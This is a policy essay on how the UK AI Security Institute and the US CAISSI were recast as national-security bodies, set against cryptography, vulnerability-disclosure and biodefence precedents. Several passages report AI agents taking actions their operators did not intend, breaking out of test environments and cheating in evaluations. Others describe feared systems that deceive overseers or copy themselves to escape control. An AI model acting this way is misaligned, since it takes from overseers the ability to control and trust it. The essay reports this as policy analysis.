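# Frontier AI risk as national security work in the UK and US after 2024

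## The two institutes and what it means to treat AI risk as national security

Britain and the United States each run a small government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Each began as an "AI Safety Institute", but in 2025 both governments dropped "Safety" from the name and tied the work more closely to national security. In 2026 the US government moved much of its testing of new models towards the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence. It is hard to tell how the turn towards national security affected the testing, because governments, budgets and the companies' willingness to cooperate were all changing over the same two years.

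### The British institute

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the institute's note on its later change of name. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from fast and unexpected advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. On 14 February 2025, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

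The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI.

For most of its existence, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian ministry. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT. The UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AISI among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office, another civilian department, which coordinates the rest of government.

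AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions, and three years later little had changed. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call this reliance on goodwill, and a recent case supports this description. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI went 17 days without its usual access.

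In October 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could change the legal position. According to Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The Bill was not yet law in late November, when the Commons was considering amendments from the Lords (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

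### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and its successors have stayed there. MeriTalk reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The current name, CAISSI, dates from autumn 2026 and almost certainly follows from an executive order of 29 September. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, President Trump used that order to tell the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

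CAISSI's duties are wider than AISI's in some ways and narrower in others. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the federal government. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. It also represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, a duty with no British parallel. None of the listed duties lets it demand access to a model, so, like AISI, it tests what companies agree to show it.

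### What the institutes test for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT or Claude. The models that qualify change quickly. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an ability that testers find in a closed model before its release may be publicly available within a year, whatever the closed model's developer does.

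Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before the public can use it. For instance, a company might give AISI early access to a new model, and AISI's researchers might set it hacking tasks of increasing length and note where it starts to fail. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament, AI minister Narayan (2026) reported that the length of cyber task frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Such a test can show that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks one, since the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. DSIT acknowledged this at the start and said the institute would never certify a system as "safe".

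Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use AI to do harm. For example, a criminal gang could use a model to find flaws in a hospital's network and then break in. Criminals can already get help from search engines, manuals and other criminals, so testers try to measure uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do something dangerous compared with the other tools available. They might give two groups of beginners the same laboratory problem, one with the model and the other with only a web browser, and compare how far each gets. A model that recites a textbook could look alarming in a transcript but give almost no uplift.

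The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. This risk involves no human attacker. Real cases turned up in the summer of 2026. Narayan told Parliament that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. The Commons committee mentions agents that broke out of their test environments. These cases are mild compared with what researchers fear, which is a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself elsewhere or adapts when people try to stop it.

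In 2023 DSIT made societal harms one of AISI's four areas of evaluation and listed psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, discrimination and trust in institutions under it. These harms are diffuse, so a chatbot that gives slightly biased advice to millions of people may do a good deal of damage without any one conversation counting as an incident.

The categories overlap, which matters when judging later what survived. DSIT's 2023 list includes persuasion both among the tools a malicious actor might use, alongside cybercrime and chemistry, and among societal impacts. If the societal heading were dropped, a team studying how chatbots change people's minds could continue under the misuse heading. AISI still lists "Human Influence" among its research areas.

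### Security as a kind of claim

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, gives the standard account of what happens when a government starts calling something a security matter. It treats security as a claim people make rather than a condition a country has or lacks. A speaker with some authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, such as a state, a people or a way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains room for exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal rules. Making the claim is a "securitising move", and it becomes securitisation only if the audience accepts it.

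The theory examines what the claim of a threat allows people to do, and leaves open whether the threat is real. The scholars who developed it were still wary of the process, and generally preferred issues to stay in, or return to, ordinary politics, where opponents can argue about the trade-offs in public.

Kyle's announcement of February 2025 fits most of the scheme, but it lacked an exceptional measure. The speaker was a cabinet minister at the Munich Security Conference. The threatened object, in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The audience included allied governments in the hall. It also included Parliament, through a written statement in which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spoke of a duty to defend "our democratic way of life". AISI got a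 criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and closer ties to a defence laboratory, but no new powers. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and he presented the announcement partly as a way to build public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption. In the book's terms, this was a securitising move with a fairly ordinary bureaucratic result.

The American announcement is odder. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the same statement gave the renamed body the job of evaluating AI for risks to national security.

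Better candidates for exceptional measures come from 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, uses a classified threshold of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. The White House's request to keep new models from an ally's testers is another candidate, and the British clause on inspecting foreign companies might become a third. None of these depended on renaming an institute. The theory works best for public speeches, but much of the change at the two institutes came through staffing, agreements and classification rules, without speeches.

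### Four things that can change separately

A government can change an institute's name, its mandate, the agency that hosts it, and who may see its results. Commentary on the renamings tends not to distinguish between these changes.

The American record shows that an institute's name can change with little change to its mandate. A few days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept "safety" in the name and gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The name changed again before publication, but FedScoop still judged the main role to be more or less the same. The change from CAISI to CAISSI is a clearer example, because the duties NIST now lists match those Lutnick announced in 2025 almost word for word. "SI" has replaced "AI", and references to one NIST laboratory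 have become references to NIST staff.

In February 2025 the British government changed AISI's mandate but left the institute in DSIT for another seventeen months. It announced that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it added fraud and child sexual abuse images to the institute's concerns. AISI kept its name when it later left DSIT, and the official reasons for the move had little to do with security. The government wanted to run AI strategy and the use of AI in public services from the centre, and AISI moved with them.

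In 2023, when the institute still had "safety" in its name, DSIT argued that only governments could run tests touching on national security, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. In the United States, CAISSI's duties still refer to unclassified evaluations, as CAISI's did, although the June 2026 order divided the field into classified and unclassified work.

### When work counts as continued

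To say that a line of testing "continued" after a renaming could mean very little, for instance that a web page still mentions it. Five questions make the claim harder to satisfy:

1. Does the institute's mandate still cover the work?
2. Are the money and the staff for it still there?
3. Do companies still give the testers access to models, early enough to be useful?
4. Do the testers still produce results?
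5. Could those results affect a decision?

A line of work can pass some of these and fail others. In September 2026 AISI lost its usual early access to American models for 17 days but kept its mandate. In the United States, CAISSI is directed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its duties name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not loss of control. Yet its research blog has a piece on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, a closely related subject. An institute may therefore work on a subject its mandate omits, so an omission is only a reason to look further.

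Testers can produce results without publishing them. A year with fewer public reports might therefore mean that they did less testing, or that they did the same amount and classified the results. The difference matters for knowing whether the work continued, but either way the public has fewer results to use in judging a new model.

The standard for the last question should be modest. Neither institute has ever had a veto over a release, so it would be unfair to fault the renamed bodies for lacking one. AISI claims that its access lets it support companies' own safety decisions. A finding would meet that standard if it led a developer to repair a safeguard before launch or a ministry to patch its systems.

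### The missing alternative

Even if cyber testing passes on all five counts and work on bias fails on the first, that wouldn't show that the security mandate saved cyber testing and ended the work on bias. The mandate's effect depends on what would have happened without it, and there are at least two serious possibilities. The institute might have stayed broader and kept working through the 2023 list, including societal impacts, in which case it lost some of that work because of the mandate. It might instead have closed, in which case the mandate saved whatever work was left.

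The alternative to a security-focused institute probably differed between the two countries. In the UK, AISI had money, staff and a reputation by early 2025. Security had been in its remit from the start, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said at the renaming that it had been the focus all along. Closure looks unlikely, so a broader institute is the more natural comparison. The American body was in a weaker position. Axios reported that it had been bracing for changes since Trump took office and had been left out of that winter's AI summit in Paris. Abolition was at least imaginable. The abandoned draft name shows that officials were willing, within days of the announcement, to keep the word "safety", but it is weaker evidence that they would have funded broader work.

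If a programme shrank before anyone invoked security, the security framing didn't cause it to shrink. If one country dropped a line of work and the other kept it under a similar mandate, the mandate alone is a poor explanation. But this comparison covers only two countries, and they aren't independent, because both institutes rely on many of the same American companies. A White House request to those companies caused the interruption of September 2026, and it would probably have disrupted an AI Safety Institute just as much.

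## How security agencies handled cybersecurity and biodefence before AI

American and British security agencies worked on civilian technology for decades before they took an interest in AI models. They helped write the encryption standards that banks rely on, and they looked for flaws in commercial software. After 2001 the American government also funded extensive research on dangerous pathogens in the name of defence. This record gives some idea of how a security mandate might affect AI testing, although the comparison is imperfect.

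The NSA and GCHQ both break into foreign communications and help protect communications at home, and these two jobs conflict when an agency finds a flaw in popular software. While the flaw stays unfixed, the agency can use it against foreign targets, but any criminal or foreign government that finds it can use it too. If the agency tells the software's maker, the maker can fix the flaw for everyone, but the agency can then no longer rely on it for spying.

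### The NSA and the first encryption standards

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, asked for proposals for a cipher to protect sensitive government data. According to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022), the bureau had no cryptographers on its staff, so the NSA evaluated the submissions. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a modified IBM design. IBM had wanted a 64-bit key, but the NSA successfully pressed for 56 bits. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so cutting eight bits left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try.

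The NSA also strengthened the tables that DES uses to scramble data, according to Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. He was one of seven experts who contributed assessments to *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Felten knew of no technical reason for the shorter key, which did not make the cipher faster, and thought it might be an early sign of the NSA's "mixed motives". The short key eventually left DES open to attack. In 1997 volunteers linked thousands of computers and found a DES key in 96 days, and a year later a purpose-built $250,000 machine found one in 56 hours.

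In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress tried to settle which agency was in charge by making NIST responsible for civilian standards and telling it to use the NSA for technical advice. Two years later the agencies signed an agreement that, in Kostyuk and Landau's reading, gave the NSA more control than Congress seems to have intended. Each agency put three members on a joint working group, but either could take a dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and Defense was very likely to win. For years the NSA also filled the seat meant for its information-security side with someone from signals intelligence.

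One example is the Clipper chip, an encryption system for which government agencies would hold copies of every key, split into parts, so that investigators could listen in. The NSA designed the algorithm and kept it classified. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, 2 of them supportive, but approved it in February 1994. The cryptographer Matt Blaze soon showed that users could encrypt calls with the system while keeping the keys out of the government's reach, and Clipper never caught on. NIST's members of the working group had also objected to Clipper, but the NSA's members had overridden them. Because the group met in private, cryptographers outside it concluded that NIST wasn't listening.

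NIST replaced DES differently. From 1997 it ran an open international competition, held meetings alongside academic conferences, and invited researchers to publish attacks on one another's designs. Of fifteen full submissions, only one came solely from American designers. A Belgian design won and became the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The NSA did not enter, and it later approved the winner for protecting classified data. The competition showed that a civilian agency could produce a standard that both outside researchers and intelligence agencies trusted if it worked in public, which NIST soon failed to do.

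### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. Computers usually make them with a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that look random. An eavesdropper who can predict those bits can work out the key, so even a strong cipher gives little protection.

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC for short) is a generator built on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a kind of multiplication. Multiplying a point by a number gives another point on the curve, and this is easy to do. Working backwards from the result to the number is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible when the numbers are large. The standard recommended two particular points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and repeats two steps:

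1. Multiply P by the current state. The x-coordinate of the result becomes the new state, *s*.
2. Multiply Q by *s*. Drop 16 bits from the x-coordinate of the result and output the rest.

Someone who sees the output normally can't recover *s*. But suppose whoever chose the points started with a secret number *d* and set P = *d*Q. They can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which gives a list of candidates that includes the point *s*Q. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *ds*Q, which equals *s*P, and the x-coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. They can find the right candidate by checking against the next output, and can then compute everything the generator produces from that point on.

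Nobody else can work out *d* by studying P and Q. The published standard looks the same whether or not a back door exists, so the only protection is to know how the NSA chose the points.

The NSA also sought approval for Dual_EC quietly. Before bringing it to NIST, the agency took it to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), where few universities are members because of the high fees, and to an international body that admits only national standards organisations. An NSA memo called the effort "a challenge in finesse". NIST then based its own recommendation on the ANSI work.

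NIST learned of the possible back door in Dual_EC in 2005, as a member of the ANSI group. In 2006, researchers showed that the generator's output was measurably biased, which is a basic failure in a random number generator. Felten thinks either problem should have disqualified Dual_EC. The NSA said the bias needed no fix, and NIST accepted this. The obvious fix was to discard more bits of the output, which would also have closed the back door because an attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess.

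NIST compromised over the possible back door. It added a method for generating other points but recommended the original ones, and it required any product seeking its validation to include them. NIST later explained that it had thought a back door unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the algorithm as specified. It had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time, so it relied on the NSA, which had many.

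NIST published the recommendation, which included the Dual_EC algorithm, in 2006. The next year two researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible back door at a public conference. In response to a magazine column about it, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. The cr.yp.to blog (2014) counts 73 certificates that NIST issued for Dual_EC implementations between July 2008 and March 2014. Certificates don't show how many people used the algorithm, but it was the default in some versions of a widely sold cryptography library from the company RSA.

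In September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within five days NIST reopened the standard containing Dual_EC for comment, and that month it advised people to stop using the algorithm. It removed Dual_EC from its recommendations in April 2014. NIST had begun reviewing its procedures in November 2013, but the outside experts held their first call nine days after the removal, so they explained the failure only after the fact. Felten judged it highly likely that the NSA had created a back door and thought that NIST had acted in good faith. A NIST employee told the experts that the agency had asked itself whether it believed there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

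The visiting committee told NIST to hire more cryptographers and to be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST finished revising its procedures in March 2016 and now requires standards to acknowledge the NSA's contributions. Kostyuk and Landau found that NIST remained the main international source of encryption standards, helped by years of open work with academics and the lack of a credible replacement. This history matters for AI because NIST oversees CAISSI, which joined the NSA in issuing guidance on AI incidents in October 2026 (NSA, 2026).

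### Deciding which flaws to keep

The NSA probably created the weakness in Dual_EC, but agencies much more often find weaknesses that software companies made by accident. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide what to do with them. The process covers zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* sets out the steps in the original 2010 charter. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends either disclosing it to the maker or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies on the board, which include the NSA and civilian departments. These agencies have five days to say how disclosure would affect their work, and they vote if they can't agree. If the board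 decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to withhold, it reviews the flaw each year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting it.

The review has large gaps. Agencies can skip it for flaws they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or get from a foreign partner under a similar understanding, although they must tell the board about them. Agencies also didn't follow the procedure for its first few years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and it did so internally. The public learned of the process in 2014, when officials were denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the software that protects web traffic.

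The WannaCry attack in 2017 showed that attackers can steal a software flaw they didn't find themselves. This weakened the usual case for keeping flaws secret, which is that nobody else is likely to find them. The NSA had found a flaw in Windows and built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May it became part of WannaCry, malicious software that locked up computers and demanded payment. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the attack reached more than 150 countries and briefly sidelined Britain's National Health Service.

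It is less clear that the NSA should have disclosed the flaw much earlier, since outsiders don't know what intelligence it gathered in the meantime. The Cipher Brief noted that the agency reportedly warned Microsoft before the attack. Microsoft issued a patch in March, but disclosure protects only people whose machines are then updated, and many of the victims hadn't installed the patch.

The White House published a revised charter that November, which put the National Security Council in charge and favoured disclosure more clearly. Officials had long claimed to disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but they gave no totals, so outsiders could learn little from the claim. Congress then required annual reports, including an unclassified part for the public. By early 2025 the government had released one, for fiscal 2023. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*,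 from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, is a single page. It reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 10 it had held back in earlier years. It doesn't give the number withheld. The law also requires the number later patched, but the agencies don't collect it. The reporting duty that produced this page is the only part of the process that Congress has put into law.

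Britain leaves more of the decision about whether to disclose a flaw to the agency itself than the US does. GCHQ (2018) published an outline of its Equities Process and admitted that it keeps some flaws secret. In IT Pro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then the technical director of GCHQ's defensive arm, said the default was to disclose. A technical panel, a GCHQ board and an oversight committee handle the decisions, and each decision is reviewed within a year. The Cipher Brief quotes Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, as saying that the process runs inside the agency, whereas the American one involves other parts of government.

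Britain has an outside inspector for the process. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers, began examining it at the request of GCHQ's director. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes two visits to GCHQ and recommendations on how it makes these decisions. According to *The Equities Process*, published by the commissioner's office, regulations gave this oversight a legal basis in December 2022. The inspector can see the cases, which readers of the American page cannot, but the public has to rely on the inspector's account for much of what happens.

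### Two experiments in openness

GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the best evidence that an intelligence agency can do useful work in public. The government opened it in October 2016, bringing together several bodies, including GCHQ's information-security arm and the national computer emergency response team. The NCSC has a London office, gives plain advice to companies and the public, helps victims of cyberattacks and publishes an annual review. It later became one of AISI's partners.

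One objection to putting a public adviser inside a spy agency is that companies will hesitate to confide in it. Levy defended the arrangement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He argued that if the NCSC were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would still hunt for flaws, and the defenders would be less likely to hear about them or have a say. Levy was an insider, but his argument is reasonable. NIST was outside the NSA, and this did not help it much with Dual_EC because it lacked the expertise to argue. The NCSC had the expertise and, through its chief executive, a part in the final decisions about flaws, but it was not independent of GCHQ.

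The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) is closer still to AI testing, because it examined a private company's products for the government. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, had become a large supplier to British networks when it opened the centre in Oxfordshire in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could inspect the company's equipment and source code. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government set up an oversight board the following year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and British telecoms companies (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020).

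In its fourth annual report, the HCSEC Oversight Board said that problems in Huawei's engineering processes had created new risks in British networks, and that it could offer only limited assurance that these were under control. One reason was that testers could not reliably show that the code they had inspected was the code running in the equipment. A year later the board found no material progress. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not blame the Chinese state, a distinction that a purely political exercise would probably have blurred.

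The reports' effect on policy is harder to judge. In January 2020, after two very critical reports, the government still decided to give Huawei a limited role in Britain's 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July, after new American sanctions restricted Huawei's access to chips. The published findings gave Parliament and the network operators solid evidence for their arguments, but American pressure seems to have mattered more to the final decision.

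Similar oversight elsewhere may be less candid. GCHQ risked little by criticising a Chinese supplier, and the reports described Huawei's failings without revealing GCHQ's own methods. Huawei tolerated the arrangement because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. A board examining a favoured domestic company, or one that could easily withdraw, might have found it harder to be so blunt.

### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

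Biodefence also involves a conflict between defence and offence. Scientists preparing for an attack may need to handle the agents an attacker would use and work out how an attack might succeed, so a defensive programme can look much like an offensive one to outsiders. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but allows work on dangerous agents for protective and peaceful purposes.

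In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and companies' trade secrets. That September, *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects to assess biological threats. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

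Officials maintained that the projects were defensive and legal. Some arms-control experts doubted this, and pointed out that Washington would have been alarmed to find another country doing the same. The United States hadn't mentioned the projects in the annual declarations that members of the Convention make to reassure one another. Administration officials also told the *Times* that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol, which would have set up a system for checking members' programmes.

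Weeks later, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly half a billion dollars in fiscal 2001 to around $4 billion in 2002, according to tallies by the Center for Biosecurity, an American research group. It stayed in the billions for the rest of the decade, paying for vaccines, drug stockpiles, laboratories and a generation of specialists.

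In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that grants for work on a few likely weapons agents had soared while grants for microbes of greater importance to public health had fallen. The leaders of the National Institutes of Health replied that the biodefence money was new, and that Congress would not otherwise have given it to them for other microbes. The grant figures alone couldn't settle the dispute because it depended on what would have happened without the security programme, a problem that also affects AI testing.

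In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters. Ivins had died by suicide that summer, as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case. Part of the evidence was a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask that Ivins kept. The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its methods. Their panel reported in 2011 that the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed, and that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The panel did not assess the rest of the evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty.

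If the FBI was right, the most serious biological attack in recent American history came from inside the defence programme. The government responded by building more laboratories and training more people to work with dangerous agents. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that no single agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. The expansion may still have been worthwhile, since vaccines and trained staff are valuable, but the government had tracked its spending much more carefully than the risks that the spending created.

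### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011, ten years after the anthrax letters, the debate moved from secret work to open science. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on genetic changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams, hoping the results would help health officials spot a dangerous strain in nature.

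The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers before publication. The board could advise but could not block them. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. It had never asked for this before. Supporters of the advice feared that the papers would help a terrorist or a careless laboratory. Opponents answered that public-health laboratories abroad needed the details for surveillance, and that too many people already had them for secrecy to work.

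Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of work. In February a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu experts, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. Nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to those with a good reason to see them. In March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, backing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared in full that spring and summer, although the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

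The board has had critics on both sides, but its main problem was timing. By the time it saw the work, the experiments were over, reviewers had read the papers and Fouchier had presented results at a conference. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to screen the research they fund for such risks much earlier. Testing an AI model shortly before its release has the same problem, since the company has already trained the model and has strong reasons to release it.

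### What to expect from AI testing, and where the analogy fails

The cases suggest that security work lasts. The NSA kept its expertise in codes through every political change after the 1970s, and biodefence spending continued after the panic that started it had passed. If AI follows the pattern, testing for cyber and biological misuse should survive a change of government better than work without a security purpose. But biodefence money followed an attack that killed five people, whereas the two AI institutes got their new names without one, so their budgets may not grow in the same way.

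An intelligence agency with mixed motives is probably most tempted to withhold results from cyber tests and least tempted to withhold results about loss of control. It can use a model that is good at finding software flaws, and it might prefer to keep quiet about a trick that defeats a foreign model's safeguards, much as it might with a flaw in Windows. It has little to gain from a model that escapes its operators' control, so it is more likely to neglect that risk than to withhold results about it.

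In these precedents, security bodies generally published information when they were required or expected to. The NSA did not volunteer its part in Dual_EC, and the American government published its only count of disclosed flaws under a legal duty, several years late. HCSEC's critical reports came from a board that was expected to publish every year. GCHQ is a partial exception because it outlined its Equities Process without being forced to. An AI institute with no duty to report might still publish a good deal, but it could easily stop.

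The largest difference with AI is that private companies build and hold the models, have much of the expertise and decide whether to release a model. For much of the Cold War, the NSA knew more about codes than anyone outside government and could classify what it knew. HCSEC dealt with a supplier that wanted access to British networks, while AISI depends on companies that have less to lose by refusing to cooperate.

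AI has also sped up the discovery of flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found 231 "critical" or "important" bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica article reprinted by Techdirt. The American disclosure process accounted for 39 flaws in all of fiscal 2023. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many of the SharePoint bugs may never have been useful to a spy, but a board that gives every agency five days to comment on each flaw was not built for such numbers. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that AI-discovered flaws require changes to the process. The US government has also started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the response to such flaws. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought its promises were overblown but expected it to help organisations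 decide what to patch first.

A software flaw usually has a fix. Once Microsoft patches Windows, a stolen tool such as EternalBlue stops working on every machine that installs the update. A dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to remove, because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. A company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a tester who finds the danger after release can do little except help others prepare.

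## 2023 to 2024: safety institutes with security work already inside them

Both AI institutes worked with intelligence and defence officials well before either government removed "Safety" from its institute's name. Britain put the director of GCHQ on an advisory board two months before AISI existed, and in October 2024 President Biden gave the NSA a formal role in testing AI models. The original plans also covered bias, discrimination and other harms outside national security, but the institutes' two joint tests of new models in late 2024 left these out.

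### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million. A "foundation model" is a large general-purpose AI model. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and AISI in November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that, besides its safety research, the taskforce had been looking for uses of AI in public services and building up Britain's own AI capabilities. DSIT gave the safety research to the new institute and kept the other two jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* describes the body's purpose under all three names as dealing with the risks of AI, which isn't quite right because it leaves out those two jobs.

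In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven initial members of its advisory board. Three were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The taskforce said it wanted security officials because some of the risks involved national security. Two other members, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers. The remaining two were Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the Bletchley summit for the Prime Minister, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

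The board went on to advise AISI, which still listed Keast-Butler and Collins as board members in May 2024. Their membership shows that the intelligence agencies had input from the start, but it is weak evidence about the researchers' daily work, because advisers don't run a research programme.

The taskforce's first partners had a wider range of interests than its board. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, worked on cyber risks. ARC Evals, a nonprofit, had tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The Collective Intelligence Project, another nonprofit, lent the taskforce its two founders to design "social evaluations". By October there were 11 partners, and the official summary of Hogarth's second progress report, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, described them as covering biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. The summary's description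 did not mention social evaluations, though that work may have continued.

The Bletchley summit had similar priorities. In its introduction for participants, the UK government said the meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control, and pointed to other international bodies already working on other harms. AISI's remit was broader. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as running "from social harms like bias and misinformation, to the most unlikely but extreme risk", which was humanity losing control of AI completely.

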